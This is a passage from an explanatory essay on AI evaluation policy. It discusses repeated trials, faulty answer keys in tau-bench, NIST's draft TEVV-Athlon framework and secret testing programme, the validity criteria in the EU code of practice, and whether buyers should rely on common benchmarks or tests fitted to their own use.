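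Their criticism is fair for agents that will act alone, but "neglects" is somewhat too strong. The researchers themselves say that the draft mentions robustness, sensitivity to prompts and worst-case behaviour. It presents them as options rather than requirements. Requiring five runs per task would also multiply the cost of every benchmark by five, and someone who wants only an average over a wide field usually learns more from new tasks than from repeated runs. Repeated runs should be compulsory when the claim is about consistency.

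According to the Princeton comment, some answer keys in τ-bench's airline tasks were wrong, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. A regulator that had put reliability scores from the original tasks into a rule would have penalised some agents for errors in the answer keys.

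The international network's document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends running several trials per task and choosing statistics that suit the purpose, such as an average for typical performance or a worst case for risk. Its advice on logs and settings makes replication easier, but it doesn't explain how to carry out a replication. The network excludes red-teaming and says that tests of agents need further guidance, so an evaluator couldn't plan a test like Zero Energy from this document alone. The document also doesn't explain how to interpret results, which is what a buyer or minister most needs.

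The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models instead names the qualities that evaluations should have. According to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, these are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a score reflects the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the test. Repeated trials help by ruling out chance, but someone still has to inspect the tasks and the judging. External validity requires realistic tasks and stress tests, and a benchmark suite provides it only if its tasks resemble real use. Replication is the way to check reproducibility, and a repeat of the test by an outsider is much stronger evidence than the mere possibility of one.

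NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the rest of the name refers to an athletics contest. An organisation starts from its own goals, then chooses "events" and tools that produce data on what it wants to measure. The shoe shop could include repeated complaints, a sample of past requests and a payment failure in one assessment. The framework is flexible enough for any of the four designs, so an organisation could follow it and still pick the wrong one.

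NIST holds the questions for its testing programme and does not disclose them, which makes contamination and selective reporting harder. PYMNTS reports that entry is voluntary and that the programme will grow in four phases, starting with a limited number of models and tasks. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets. A developer that does badly on its own private tests may also decide not to enter, so the participants may not represent the market. An independent score from NIST would replicate a developer's result only if both tested the same claim.

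### Common standards or tests fitted to each use

Common tests make relative decisions easier. If every supplier runs the same tasks under the same rules, a buyer can compare ten systems without testing any of them, and a supplier can't choose only the test on which it scores best. Governments can track progress from year to year. Small organisations benefit most, because a company with two engineers can't build and check a large test suite. NIST considers its statistical guidance, AI 800-3, useful to procurers as well as researchers, and shared methods for stating uncertainty would help buyers judge whether one system's lead over another is due to chance.

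Fitted tests are better for absolute decisions. A hospital and a shoe shop could rent the same model, but they would give it different requests, different mistakes would be serious, and different people would check the work. They can't both judge from a single score on a common suite whether the model is good enough. Developers also have less opportunity to train for tests that each customer draws from private records. However, a customer may build a poor test, and a supplier that designs the test itself can make it too easy.

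Much of this disagreement goes away if evaluators share a procedure but choose their own tasks. A standard could require every evaluator to record exactly which system it tested, count every run, including failed ones, keep the transcripts, have people check a sample of the judging, and state the margin of error. The hospital would apply those rules to its own patient records and the shop to its own refund requests. Their scores still couldn't go into one ranking, but an outsider could check either one.

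The case for common tests is stronger for dangerous abilities, because the victims of an attack are not the model's customers and had no say in its testing. A shared core of secret, regularly replaced tasks would let governments hold all developers to the same limit. Developers and outside evaluators would still need freedom to add their own tests, since a model that passes the shared core may have a dangerous ability that its designers didn't think to test.
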